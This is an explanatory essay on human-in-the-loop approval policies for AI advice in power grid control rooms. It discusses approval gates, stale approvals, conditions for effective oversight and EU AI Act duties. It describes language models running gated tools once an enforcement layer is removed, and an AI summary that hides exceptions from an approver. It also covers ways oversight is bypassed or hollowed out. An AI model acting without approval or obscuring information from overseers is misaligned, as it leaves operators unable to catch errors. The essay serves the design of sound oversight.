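# Human-in-the-loop policies for AI recommendations in power grids and other safety-critical control systems

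## AI recommendations in the control room and the person who approves them

A human-in-the-loop policy requires a named, qualified person to approve an AI system's recommendation before it takes effect. Companies that run power grids, process plants and other hazardous systems adopt such policies when they bring AI advice into their control rooms, and often cite them as a reason the advice is safe to use. In a power grid, this person is the operator on shift in the control room, and the recommendation might be to open a circuit breaker, shift generation from one power plant to another, or postpone a maintenance job. The software and the work procedure include an approval step that holds the recommendation until the operator approves, changes or rejects it.

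### What a grid control room does

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and no line or transformer can carry more than its rated power for long. Operators in transmission control rooms manage both requirements on the high-voltage network. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) count about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

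The data arrive through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. Devices in the substations report which breakers are open, how much power each line carries and what the voltage is. Some readings are missing or wrong, so a second program, the state estimator, combines them with a model of the network to compute the most consistent estimate of the whole grid's state. Choi and colleagues report that it usually finishes within 60 seconds and solves around 99.9% of cases. They also give an example of bad input, in which a line appears to carry 58 MW although the breakers that connect it appear open. The two conflict, so either the model is out of date or a measurement is faulty, and somebody has to find out which.

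The software uses the estimated state to calculate the power flow, which shows whether generation can reach demand without overloading anything. Contingency analysis then repeats the calculation with a different element missing each time. If losing any single line or generator would overload another, the grid fails the N-1 criterion (a grid of N elements must survive on N minus one), and the operator has to act even though nothing has broken yet. These calculations follow known physics and don't need machine learning. Control rooms have relied on them for decades.

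Choi and colleagues break an operator's decision into steps, starting with a measurement and ending with a check on the result. In between, the operator judges whether the value is normal, looks for the cause, asks what will happen if it persists, finds the procedure that applies and simulates remedies. Other operators also send recommendations before anyone issues an instruction. Operators were therefore receiving advice, and turning some of it down, long before AI. Their workload has since grown. A large transmission company gets about 1,000 alarms on an ordinary day, or one every minute and a half. Choi and colleagues estimate that the 2021 Texas winter storm brought more than 100,000 a day, or more than one a second.

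Operators handle events that unfold over minutes and hours. They reschedule generation, switch lines in and out of service, adjust voltages, authorise maintenance and, in an emergency, order customers disconnected. Automatic equipment handles faster ones. A protective relay that detects a short circuit opens the breakers in a fraction of a second, and frequency control adjusts generators every few seconds. Remedial action schemes carry out a prearranged switching action whenever a specified condition occurs. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* cites such schemes as evidence that corrective switching is already normal practice.

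Machines handle these actions because people are too slow. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, issued its highest level of alert about data centres and other computing loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) describes events in which more than 1,000 MW of such load vanished within seconds, faster than an operator can respond, so no approval step could work. For relays and remedial action schemes, engineers exercise judgement earlier, when they set and test the logic. Human-in-the-loop policies govern the slower layer of control above these systems.

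### The kinds of AI advice

Forecasting is the most established use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes two machine-learning tools already in service at ERCOT, the Texas grid company. One forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects anomalies in market prices. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs as applications across the industry, and adds that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. A forecast doesn't propose an action, but dispatch software uses the demand forecast as an input, so an error in it can affect how power plants run without anyone having approved the forecast.

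A second group of tools speeds up the grid calculations themselves. A neural network learns to approximate the power flow and then gives answers much faster than the exact method. This speed would help with contingency analysis, because a grid with 5,000 elements has 5,000 possible single losses but about 12.5 million possible pairs. A fast approximation could pick out the dangerous pairs for exact study. These tools are newer than those in the first group. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* reports that researchers validated one such solver, GENCO, on the layout of a real transmission grid.

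Switching proposals are the AI recommendations closest to the operator's own decisions. When the flow on a line is likely to exceed the line's rating (congestion), the usual remedy is to pay one power plant to produce less and another to produce more. A cheaper remedy is to reroute the power by changing the connections inside a substation. Choosing a change is hard because thirty switches, each open or closed, allow more than a billion arrangements. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software from the Dutch grid company TenneT that searches these arrangements and recommends switching actions to operators for later the same day or the next day. The open-source foundation LF Energy (2026) also lists topology optimisation driven by machine learning among TenneT's measures against congestion.

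Other transmission companies besides TenneT use tools of this kind. An investigation published by Britain's system operator, NESO, found them partly developed and in operation at 13 companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, with savings of up to $100 million. Some use machine learning and others conventional optimisation. In most cases a support team runs the simulations and then advises the operators, so two groups of people see a proposal before anyone acts on it. NESO still calls the technology early-stage and puts the cost of full automation at £50–100 million over several years. In Germany, the research project *InnOpTEM* is developing four methods for the same problem, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulator. For now, the project's results also serve mainly as decision support.

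Language-model assistants are the newest AI tools in the control room. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry-funded research body, has built one called aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms and network data. In a March 2026 webinar, EPRI (2026) showed its latest addition, "basic suggested actions", which takes the tool from describing the grid to recommending what to do about it. EPRI also makes the strong claim that the design eliminates hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce. ERCOT's review is more cautious. It states that the probabilistic nature of these models limits their reliability in critical applications, and it recommends expert oversight.

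The most fully described deployment is a pilot in California that CAISO began in 2025 with the software firm OATI. CAISO runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. According to its *California ISO 2025 Year in Review*, the pilot applied large language models to requests to take a generator or line out of service for planned maintenance. Somebody must check each request to make sure the grid can spare the equipment. CAISO's staff tested the pilot's four AI agents one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate, a project member told the trade outlet Latitude Media in *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

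By mid-2026 the system was in production. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a workload of more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, some 3,000 outages active at any time, and about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. The AI now works through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, so this is the vendor's account, and its figures concern speed. He does not give an error rate or say how often reviewers overrule the software, and one would want both figures before relying on the review as a safeguard.

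### Decision support and active control

All these deployments are decision support, meaning AI that advises and cannot act on equipment. Active control is AI that can send commands to equipment, with or without prior approval. Grid companies are not rushing to adopt active control without approval. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026) rules out autonomous operation of the grid and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever". Khan writes as chief strategy officer of PJM, which coordinates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. Researchers go further in simulation. The European project AI4REALNET, whose partners include TenneT and the French grid company RTE, has autonomous AI among its research goals. But the project's platform, which Bessa presents in *AINETUS*, displays suggestions for operators to adopt, and the project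 is also developing a way to predict when an AI agent is about to fail.

Product labels are a poor guide to whether a system provides decision support or active control. CAISO's platform contains what Khuhro calls autonomous agents, but they are autonomous only in that they start an analysis when an event triggers it. They do not operate breakers. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent observes, reasons, acts through whatever tools it has, and updates its memory. The tool may be a database, a simulator or a channel for control commands. The same model can therefore move from decision support to active control if someone gives it permission to write to the control system, so an assessment of what an AI system can do to a grid should start with its connections.

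### An invented example: the overloaded line

In this invented example, a transmission line rated for 500 MW is carrying 560 MW, or 112% of its rating. The conductors take time to heat up, so the operator has 15 minutes to act before they may sag too close to the ground. An AI tool proposes opening one breaker in a nearby substation so that part of the power takes a parallel route. The tool calculates that this would reduce the load on the line to 94% of its rating.

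If the proposal is sound, it costs almost nothing, whereas rescheduling power plants costs money and takes several of those minutes. But suppose the tool's model is outdated and shows a breaker on the parallel route as closed when it is open. The diverted power would then heavily load a third line. If protection disconnects that line, its load shifts to the others, including the one already in trouble.

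The effect of an operator not responding depends on the arrangement. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action, so a breaker stays as it is until the operator agrees. If no answer comes, the system takes its fallback action, such as holding its state or handing over to conventional automation. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the switching goes ahead if the operator is busy on the telephone. With the human out of the loop, the AI opens the breaker and the operator learns of it afterwards, if at all.

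Each of these terms describes a single function, so one control room can have relays that work out of the loop, frequency control that an operator supervises, and switching that needs approval every time. Industry usage is looser. Khuhro uses "human-in-the-loop" for both the operator's final authority and the feedback operators give developers to improve the product. That feedback is useful, but it doesn't stop a wrong switching action before it happens.

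### Why approval counts as a reason for trust

Nobody can prove beforehand that an AI tool will always give correct advice about a grid, because there are too many combinations of demand, weather, outages and switch positions to test. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, reports grid companies' concerns that AI produces probabilistic outcomes while the grid obeys physical laws, and that extreme cases may lie outside the training data. ERCOT adds that engineers hesitate to trust a recommendation when they cannot see how the model reached it.

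A single proposal is easier to check than the tool that made it. The operator can simulate the grid with the breaker open and run contingency analysis on the result. Khuhro describes a design from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which the AI agents run these checks on their own recommendations. The checks would catch many bad proposals, but not the one in the example if the simulation used the same outdated model as the AI, because both would make the same mistake. An operator who spoke to the maintenance crew an hour ago might catch the mistake.

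The best argument for the approval step is that it adds a check by somebody whose information and errors differ at least partly from the machine's. The company then has to claim only that a qualified person will stop a wrong recommendation before it reaches the equipment, which is more modest and, on its face, more believable than claiming that the AI is always right. The step also suits the way grid companies already work. Control rooms have trained operators with the authority to act, and Bessa takes it as given that humans remain accountable for the outcome. Choi's slides raise the awkward question of whether AI follows NERC certification, the scheme under which operators in North America qualify. An approval requirement lets a company put off answering that question, since a certified person still makes the decision.

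An approval step alone, however, does not guard against events that the AI misses altogether. It presents the operator with what the AI has proposed, and an overload that the AI overlooked produces no proposal to approve. When an audience at an industry panel asked how to test for such events, part of the answer, in Khuhro's summary, was that humans in the loop give a missed signal "a second line of defense". Operators can provide that defense only if they watch the grid independently of the tool. Even then, their oversight may be inadequate, which Al-Refai and colleagues list as a recurring gap in all four engineering fields they survey, including power systems.

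Even when the AI makes a proposal, the operator's approval is a safeguard only if the operator is able to refuse. To refuse the switching action for the overloaded line, the operator needs some reason to doubt it, a way to check it, the authority to reject it, and enough of the 15 minutes left to do something else. A company can require approval in its procedures without giving the operator any of these.

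## What makes a human-in-the-loop policy active

A grid company that claims to have a human in the loop may mean that a written procedure requires approval, that its software holds each recommendation until somebody approves it, or that its operators actually stop wrong recommendations. Each claim needs its own evidence. A written procedure cannot stop a program that has permission to send commands. Software can hold every recommendation for an operator who then approves it without looking. A careful operator may check every recommendation even if no procedure requires it, but the operator on the next shift may not.

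A human-in-the-loop policy is active when it currently applies to every way an AI recommendation can become an action, and the person who approves the recommendation has the authority, information and time to refuse it. This gives the reviewer a real chance of stopping an error, though measurement is needed to show how often that happens.

The easiest thing to test about a policy is whether it is enforced. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, connected language models to a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network. The models could request analyses from nine tools, three of which (a line-outage simulation and two forecasting runs) needed an operator's approval. A separate software layer enforced this requirement. Across 1,416 runs with four different models, none of the three tools ran without approval.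 When the researchers removed the layer and kept the same model, all 45 runs that should have waited for approval went ahead without it. The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, too short a delay to justify leaving it out.

The experiment did not test the quality of human review, because test software played the operator. In three runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request had named two. The gate held these incomplete proposals for review, just as it held the correct ones, but the experiment does not show whether a person would have noticed the missing line. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study real operators next.

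### The approval step from start to finish

The procedure below follows one recommendation through the approval step. The recommendation's "basis" is the set of grid facts it depends on, such as the positions of particular breakers.

```
on recommendation(action):
    ticket = hold(action, basis, expiry)
    show(ticket, evidence, time left)
    wait for an answer or for expiry

    if no answer:    run fallback, record, stop
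    if approver lacks authority for this action:
                     keep holding, pass to someone who has it
    if rejected:     record, stop
    if changed:      start again with the changed action

    just before sending:
        if expired, already used, action altered or basis changed:
            cancel approval, record
            start again, or run fallback if time is short
        mark ticket as used
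        send(action)
    check the result on the grid, record it
```

The operator's approval only lets the software go on to a final check, which the command must pass before the software sends it. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, also checks actions after approval. The approval changes the recorded state, and the software then evaluates the action again under the same rules. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, use an insurance claim to show why this check is needed. An AI agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 approves one of $4,800. Before the money leaves, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs a senior reviewer. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it should no longer release the payment.

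Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases through their controller. The controller found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, held 14 of the approved actions in time and compensated for the effect of the other. The researchers wrote both the cases and the policies, so the replay demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often approvals become invalid in practice.

The action itself can also change between approval and dispatch. In *ZeroGate* (2026), trusted software reconstructs the final command just before sending it, and any change to its contents requires another approval. Marking the approval ticket as used stops the software from repeating a command if it crashes after sending it. Repeating a command to open a breaker does no harm, but repeating a command to cut a power plant's output by 50 MW would cut it by 100 MW in total. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang,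 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks the ticket as used before the action starts, so the software cannot reuse it after a crash.

Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned that an approved action can have effects that nobody approved. In their example, a company approves marking an invoice as paid, and the database then automatically inserts a notification. Similarly, a grid operator might approve opening a breaker, and a remedial action scheme might respond by disconnecting a generator, which the operator did not approve. Zhang and colleagues can hold some database changes back, compare them with what the company approved, and undo them if they differ. But an open breaker may already have overloaded other equipment, and closing it again does not undo that. The evidence on the operator's screen therefore has to include the automatic responses that the action may set off.

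### The overloaded line, with a change after approval

Suppose the overload from the earlier example begins at 14:00, so the operator has until 14:15. The AI tool again recommends opening the breaker in the nearby substation. The software holds the recommendation, stores its basis (including the position of each breaker on the parallel route) and sets the recommendation to expire at 14:05. The system that Mylonas and colleagues built also uses a five-minute expiry time by default.

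At 14:03 the operator simulates the switching, finds no new overload and approves it. Before the software sends the command, a protection system opens a breaker on the parallel route. The software's final check detects that the grid has changed since the simulation and cancels the approval. At 14:04 the tool recalculates and recommends reducing a power plant's output instead. If the software had acted on the approval, the diverted power would have overloaded a third line.

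If the breaker closes again a few seconds later, the old approval should stay invalid. Bhadane and colleagues apply this rule to any fact that changes and then changes back. The rule makes sense on a grid too, because the operator never considered a network in which that breaker was tripping and reclosing.

A delay of a few seconds between approval and dispatch will rarely matter. But advice such as TenneT's covers switching later the same day or the next day, and by then the weather, demand and the lines out for maintenance may all have changed.

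The difficult design choice is how much change should cancel an approval. Grid measurements change every few seconds, so a rule that cancelled approvals after any change would let nothing through. Bhadane and colleagues record the inputs that each decision used and ignore changes to anything else. A grid would also need tolerances. A rise from 560 to 563 MW should probably leave the approval in place, while a breaker changing position should cancel it. If tolerances are tight, the grid may change so often during a storm that the software cancels one approval after another and the operator never gets an action through.

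If the model was already outdated when the AI made its proposal, the final check will find no change and send the command, whatever the tolerance.

### Seven conditions

An active policy requires more than an approval step. The table lists the definition's conditions, which a company can test one by one.

| Condition | What must be true | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every route from a recommendation to equipment passes through the approval step | Withhold approval and try each route, including scripts, vendor connections and emergency modes |
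| Hold | Without an answer, the recommended action does not happen | Leave a recommendation unanswered in a simulator |
| Binding | An approval works once, for one exact action, until it expires or its basis changes | Alter the action or the grid state after approval |
| Authority | The approver is on shift, qualified and free to refuse this action | Compare login permissions with the duty roster and the switching rules |
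| Information | The approver can see what would expose an error, including some evidence that does not come from the AI | Plant an outdated breaker position in the tool's model and see whether any screen reveals it |
| Time | Enough of the available time remains to check, refuse and do something else | Time operators in a simulator |
| Review | The approver examines the recommendation before answering | Put known wrong recommendations before operators (a seeded-error test) |

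The policy is active at a given moment only if all seven hold:

Active = Coverage AND Hold AND Binding AND Authority AND Information AND Time AND Review

A human-in-the-loop policy is active only when all seven conditions hold. If coverage is missing, for example, a recommendation can reach the equipment without anyone seeing it, and meeting the other six conditions makes no difference on that route. If each condition held 95% of the time and they failed independently, all seven would hold only about 70% of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a storm shortens the time available, floods the screens with alarms and tempts people to switch on an emergency mode, all at once. A policy that is active nearly all year could therefore be inactive during the worst storm.

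### What the approving person needs

Research on human oversight starts from the person instead of the software and reaches similar conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A reject button would be a pseudo-option if the same switching action went ahead through another program. Coverage, hold and authority all serve causal power, and so does binding, although the paper does not discuss approvals that go stale.

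Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including an action that would reduce the risk. For the overloaded line, the operator needs to know that the breaker on the parallel route is open and that rescheduling power plants would still work. An operator who doubts the AI's recommendation but has no alternative in mind lacks epistemic access.

Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The last condition, fitting intentions, means that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. An operator whose bonus depended on low congestion costs would have a reason to approve cheap switching actions that needed closer review.

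The seven conditions in the table don't adequately cover operators' intentions. Review requires the operator to examine the recommendation, but it doesn't address what the company rewards. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override the system may stop overriding it. Approval software that requires a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for approving one would create the same bias.

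A weakness of their account is that it relies heavily on the word "sufficient". If people have sufficient knowledge only when they know enough to reduce the risk, then such people are effective almost by definition. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different levels of knowledge and power. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and use "effective" to mean effective enough in the context. A yes-or-no test for an active policy therefore needs thresholds, and someone at the grid company has to choose them, for instance by deciding how many minutes count as enough.

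Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, though they warn against reading this as a legal test. On this view, an operator who approved a bad switching action without the means to know better would not be fully responsible for it, even if the record named them as the approver. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call the result an illusion of human control, in which people bear responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

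Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions and divide the work into monitoring and intervention. Successful monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the person detects it and interprets it correctly. This is a useful refinement of epistemic access because each failure has a different remedy. The open breaker might appear only in a maintenance system that the operator cannot see, which a new display would fix. It might be on the screen among hundreds of other symbols, which better highlighting might fix. Or the operator might see it and assume that the AI had already taken it into account, which only training or a clearer statement of what the AI used would fix.

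An active human-in-the-loop policy requires a person capable of intervening and a feasible action. Capability includes permission, skill and willingness. Feasibility depends partly on the effort and cost of intervening and the harm that may follow from doing nothing.

Gaube and colleagues also describe a systemic layer above real-time oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many cases, and a compliance layer, which enforces regulations and contracts. An operator can reject a bad proposal, but if an outdated model produces another on every shift, someone in the systemic layer has to correct the model. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on four cases, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, and found that it revealed unclear roles and hidden dependencies. They did not measure whether it improved oversight.

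### Policies that are on but inactive

NERC has warned of a human who is in the loop "in name only". Ordinary design decisions can cause this, and many of them look reasonable at the time.

The simplest policy treats silence as consent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide for software developers, describes a "notify" setting in which the agent acts, tells the user and lets the user undo the result. It recommends this setting for recoverable actions, such as editing a file, and reserves a hard stop for irreversible ones. A developer could easily misclassify grid switching as recoverable because an open breaker can be closed again, although the overload it causes in the meantime may not be recoverable.

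The same guide advises presenting several approvals together to reduce interruptions. This makes sense when the actions form one plan, such as the steps of a switching sequence. When the actions are unrelated, one click covers all of them, and an operator who objects to one may have to reject the whole batch or review it again item by item. Binding requires a decision on each action, so the software has to let the operator split the batch.

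Developers may also remove the approval step gradually. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if users always approve a certain type of action, the system might start approving it automatically. But an unbroken run of approvals is weak evidence for removing the check, because it is equally consistent with excellent recommendations and with operators who have stopped reading them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for the second case, in which people click approve by reflex because there are too many prompts.

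Habit is hard to prevent because it is partly rational. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary information, is especially likely when a system performs well, because people then have good reason to attend to other work. A policy may therefore become inactive because the AI has improved, even if the software and the procedure stay the same. Fewer errors reach the operator, who becomes less likely to notice them.

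Emergency modes openly remove the human check. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes the permission settings of Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers, which range from asking before every dangerous action to a mode with no approval gates. A control room might have good reasons to want a similar mode during a storm, but the policy is suspended while that mode is on, and the company should say so. Bhadane and colleagues treat privileged access as an emergency exception that leaves a record. They also concede that their controller cannot prevent actions that bypass it. A forgotten emergency login could allow such an action.

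The approver may also lack authority. In another of Bhadane and colleagues' insurance examples, a junior underwriter approves a policy on property worth $8.2 million. The software allows this, but the company's rules reserve the decision for someone senior. The AI has also condensed three separate exceptions to the guidelines into "one material issue", so the underwriter approves a summary that hides part of the problem. Similarly, a grid operator's login could permit switching on a line shared with a neighbouring company, even though the switching rules require that company's agreement.

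### When nobody answers

A policy needs a fallback action for when no one responds to a held recommendation. The fallback might be to pass the recommendation to another operator or to keep holding it. Holding is often right for advice about a maintenance job next week, but it is dangerous for the overloaded line because the conductors keep heating in the meantime.

In such a case the deadline for an answer has to depend on how long the fallback takes. Suppose conventional control software can relieve the line in six minutes by reducing the output of a power plant. It must start by 14:09 to finish by 14:15, so the operator has nine minutes to decide instead of fifteen, and slightly less with a safety margin. The second recommendation appeared at 14:04. With the same five-minute expiry it would lapse at 14:09, just in time. If the company had set the expiry at ten minutes because operators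 had complained about being rushed, the recommendation would lapse at 14:14, too late for the fallback to relieve the line by 14:15.

Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. A switching sequence may close one breaker before opening another, and the grid may be less secure between the two steps than before or after them. If the operator does not confirm the second step, a fallback of holding the present state would leave the grid in the least secure of the three states. Each step therefore needs its own fallback, which may be to complete the sequence or to reverse it.

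The AI's own proposal may sometimes be the best fallback when the operator is on the telephone, for example if it would relieve the line in seconds and rescheduling would take six minutes. But a system that carries out the AI's recommendation when nobody answers has a human on the loop, and the company cannot then cite operator approval as its reason for trusting the advice. It needs evidence about the AI itself or about that particular action. Engineers could test the action in advance and fix the conditions under which it may run, as they do for remedial action schemes. The fallback would then depend on their tests rather than on the AI's confidence at the time.

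### Trust scores and yes-or-no flags

Companies and researchers sometimes reduce all this to a number. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, publish a formula for teams that defend computer networks. They define the AI's autonomy A and the human involvement H as

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T) and H = 1 − A

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the trust in the AI, each between 0 and 1. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust is a weighted average of how explainable the AI is, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

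Suppose someone applied this formula to the overloaded line, with both weights at 0.5, complexity at 0.8 and risk at 0.9. If trust is 0.6, human involvement is 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34. If trust rises to 0.9, involvement falls to 0.085, and at full trust it is zero, however risky the task. The permitted weights can also push the result above its intended maximum of 1. If the weights, complexity and risk are all 1 and trust is 0, human involvement is 2.

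The more serious problem is that H measures how much of the task the AI leaves to people, so an operator who approves everything unread would get the same value as one who simulates each proposal. The formula also puts autonomy and human involvement at opposite ends of one scale, so it cannot represent a system in which the AI does all the analysis and a person has an absolute veto over the result. CAISO's outage system is close to that arrangement.

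Other scores count human involvement as a reason for trust. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (2026) gives a trust score for AI used to rate companies' sustainability. Its inputs include "Domain-Expert-in-the-Loop" and "Human-Governed AI", and a higher value for either raises the score. If a grid company combined this score with a formula that reduces human involvement as trust rises, the reasoning would be circular, because the approver's presence would raise trust and so justify involving the approver less. Nobody has proposed combining the two formulas, but a company can follow the same reasoning informally when it first cites human approval as the safeguard and later cites a good record as the reason to drop that approval.

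A simple flag leaves less room for arithmetic errors but carries even less information. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) shows the log of an illustrative email agent. Its human-in-the-loop setting has an "enable" field set to true and four more fields for how, what, when and who, which is better than a bare flag. However, the approver is the person who started the task, and a language model judges whether it is time for approval. If the model is wrong, the approval step might never begin. The setting also does not record what the approver saw, when the approval would expire or what would happen without an answer, although the framework provides for approval thresholds and fallbacks elsewhere.

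*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) replaces the single flag with a function that uses the action, its parameters and the time to determine whether zero, one or two people must approve. In its financial trading example, orders up to $20,000 need no approval and larger ones need a person's approval. A grid company could let the AI rerun a forecast freely, require one operator's approval for switching and require two before disconnecting customers. A second approver does not automatically make an action safer. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

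*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) uses a profile with eight dimensions, including human oversight, instead of a single score. The profile is based on interviews with eighteen senior practitioners in fields including aviation, defence and energy. Each dimension has five levels, and a higher level is not inherently better. By the paper's standard, oversight and the other safeguards should fit the AI's authority. Requiring two signatures for every forecast would therefore be a poor fit, and it would probably teach operators to sign without reading.

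## How rules, records and tests show that the policy is active

A regulator, an insurer or the grid company's own board may want proof that a human-in-the-loop policy is active. Outside rules require some of what an active policy needs, such as a competent person with authority, and some of the records that would show the policy is active. The company has to produce most of the proof itself by inspecting its software, trying to bypass the approval step and reading its own logs.

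### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its oversight and record-keeping duties apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a grid company buys a switching tool from a software firm, the firm would be the provider and the grid company would be the deployer. A grid company that builds its own tool could be both.

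Article 12 requires providers to build automatic logging into every high-risk system, with traceability suited to the system's purpose, according to Agent Liability EU. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), where the log must identify the people who verified each result. A grid tool's log might therefore comply without naming the operator who approved an action.

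The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is broader than approval. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

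Nothing in that list requires the system to wait for an answer. A tool that operated breakers by itself might satisfy Article 14 with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who watches and has a stop button to hand. The article requires verification before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match, with exceptions for policing and border control. Compliance with Article 14 therefore doesn't show that a company's operators approve the system's actions before it takes them.

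The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A grid company would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to monitor the system and, if it had reason to think that normal use presented a risk, suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months. That is short for this purpose, because a company that audits its approvals once a year could lawfully have deleted half the year's logs before the audit. The duty also covers only logs that the AI system generates, and the record of what happened to a breaker is usually in the SCADA system.

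None of these duties applies to grid software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, including those in electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, and did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26.

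Systems already on the market by the starting date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type of system, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A private grid company could use an exempt switching tool for many years, though it is unclear whether retraining the tool's model counts as a significant change.

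### When grid software counts as high-risk

Software used to supply electricity is on the Act's list only if it is a safety component. *Recital 55* describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property. Under the 2026 amendment, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

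According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that a tool is high-risk only if its deployer is a company that the authorities have designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at one company but not at another.

The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* exclude much of the AI advice that control rooms now use from the high-risk category. They exclude demand forecasting, and they exclude a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage and leaves the operator to switch loads, because that system does not act by itself and is one precaution among several. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but another anomaly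 detector, whose findings an operator checks, is not. The difference between these two is unclear, since a system that supports a decision also leaves it to a person.

The tool in the overloaded-line example looks like optimisation if the provider sells it as a way to cut congestion costs, but it has a safety function if sold as a way to stop lines sagging towards the ground. Even the cost-cutting version would be a safety component if its failure endangered people. The company might reply that a failure would not endanger anyone because an operator approves every action. If that argument succeeded, the approval step would exempt the tool from a law on human oversight, although nobody had shown that the operators catch errors.

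The examples may still change. The Commission describes the guidelines as a draft on its page, and the consultation on them closed on 23 June 2026, about two weeks before the European Parliament and the Council signed off the new definition.

### The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They mainly object that it addresses only providers, although deployers are responsible for many causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and whether anyone holds the overseer accountable for the outcome. For example, the vendor of a switching tool can display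 a warning about over-reliance, but it cannot stop a grid company from giving one operator two people's work on a night shift.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close the gap by reading the two articles together. If Article 26 requires competent, trained and supported overseers, and Article 14 treats automation bias as a danger to oversight, deployers should also have to address the causes of that bias that they control. They call this reading plausible, but no court has tested it on a grid company. The 2026 amendment relaxed a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures that support the development of that knowledge, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a given level.

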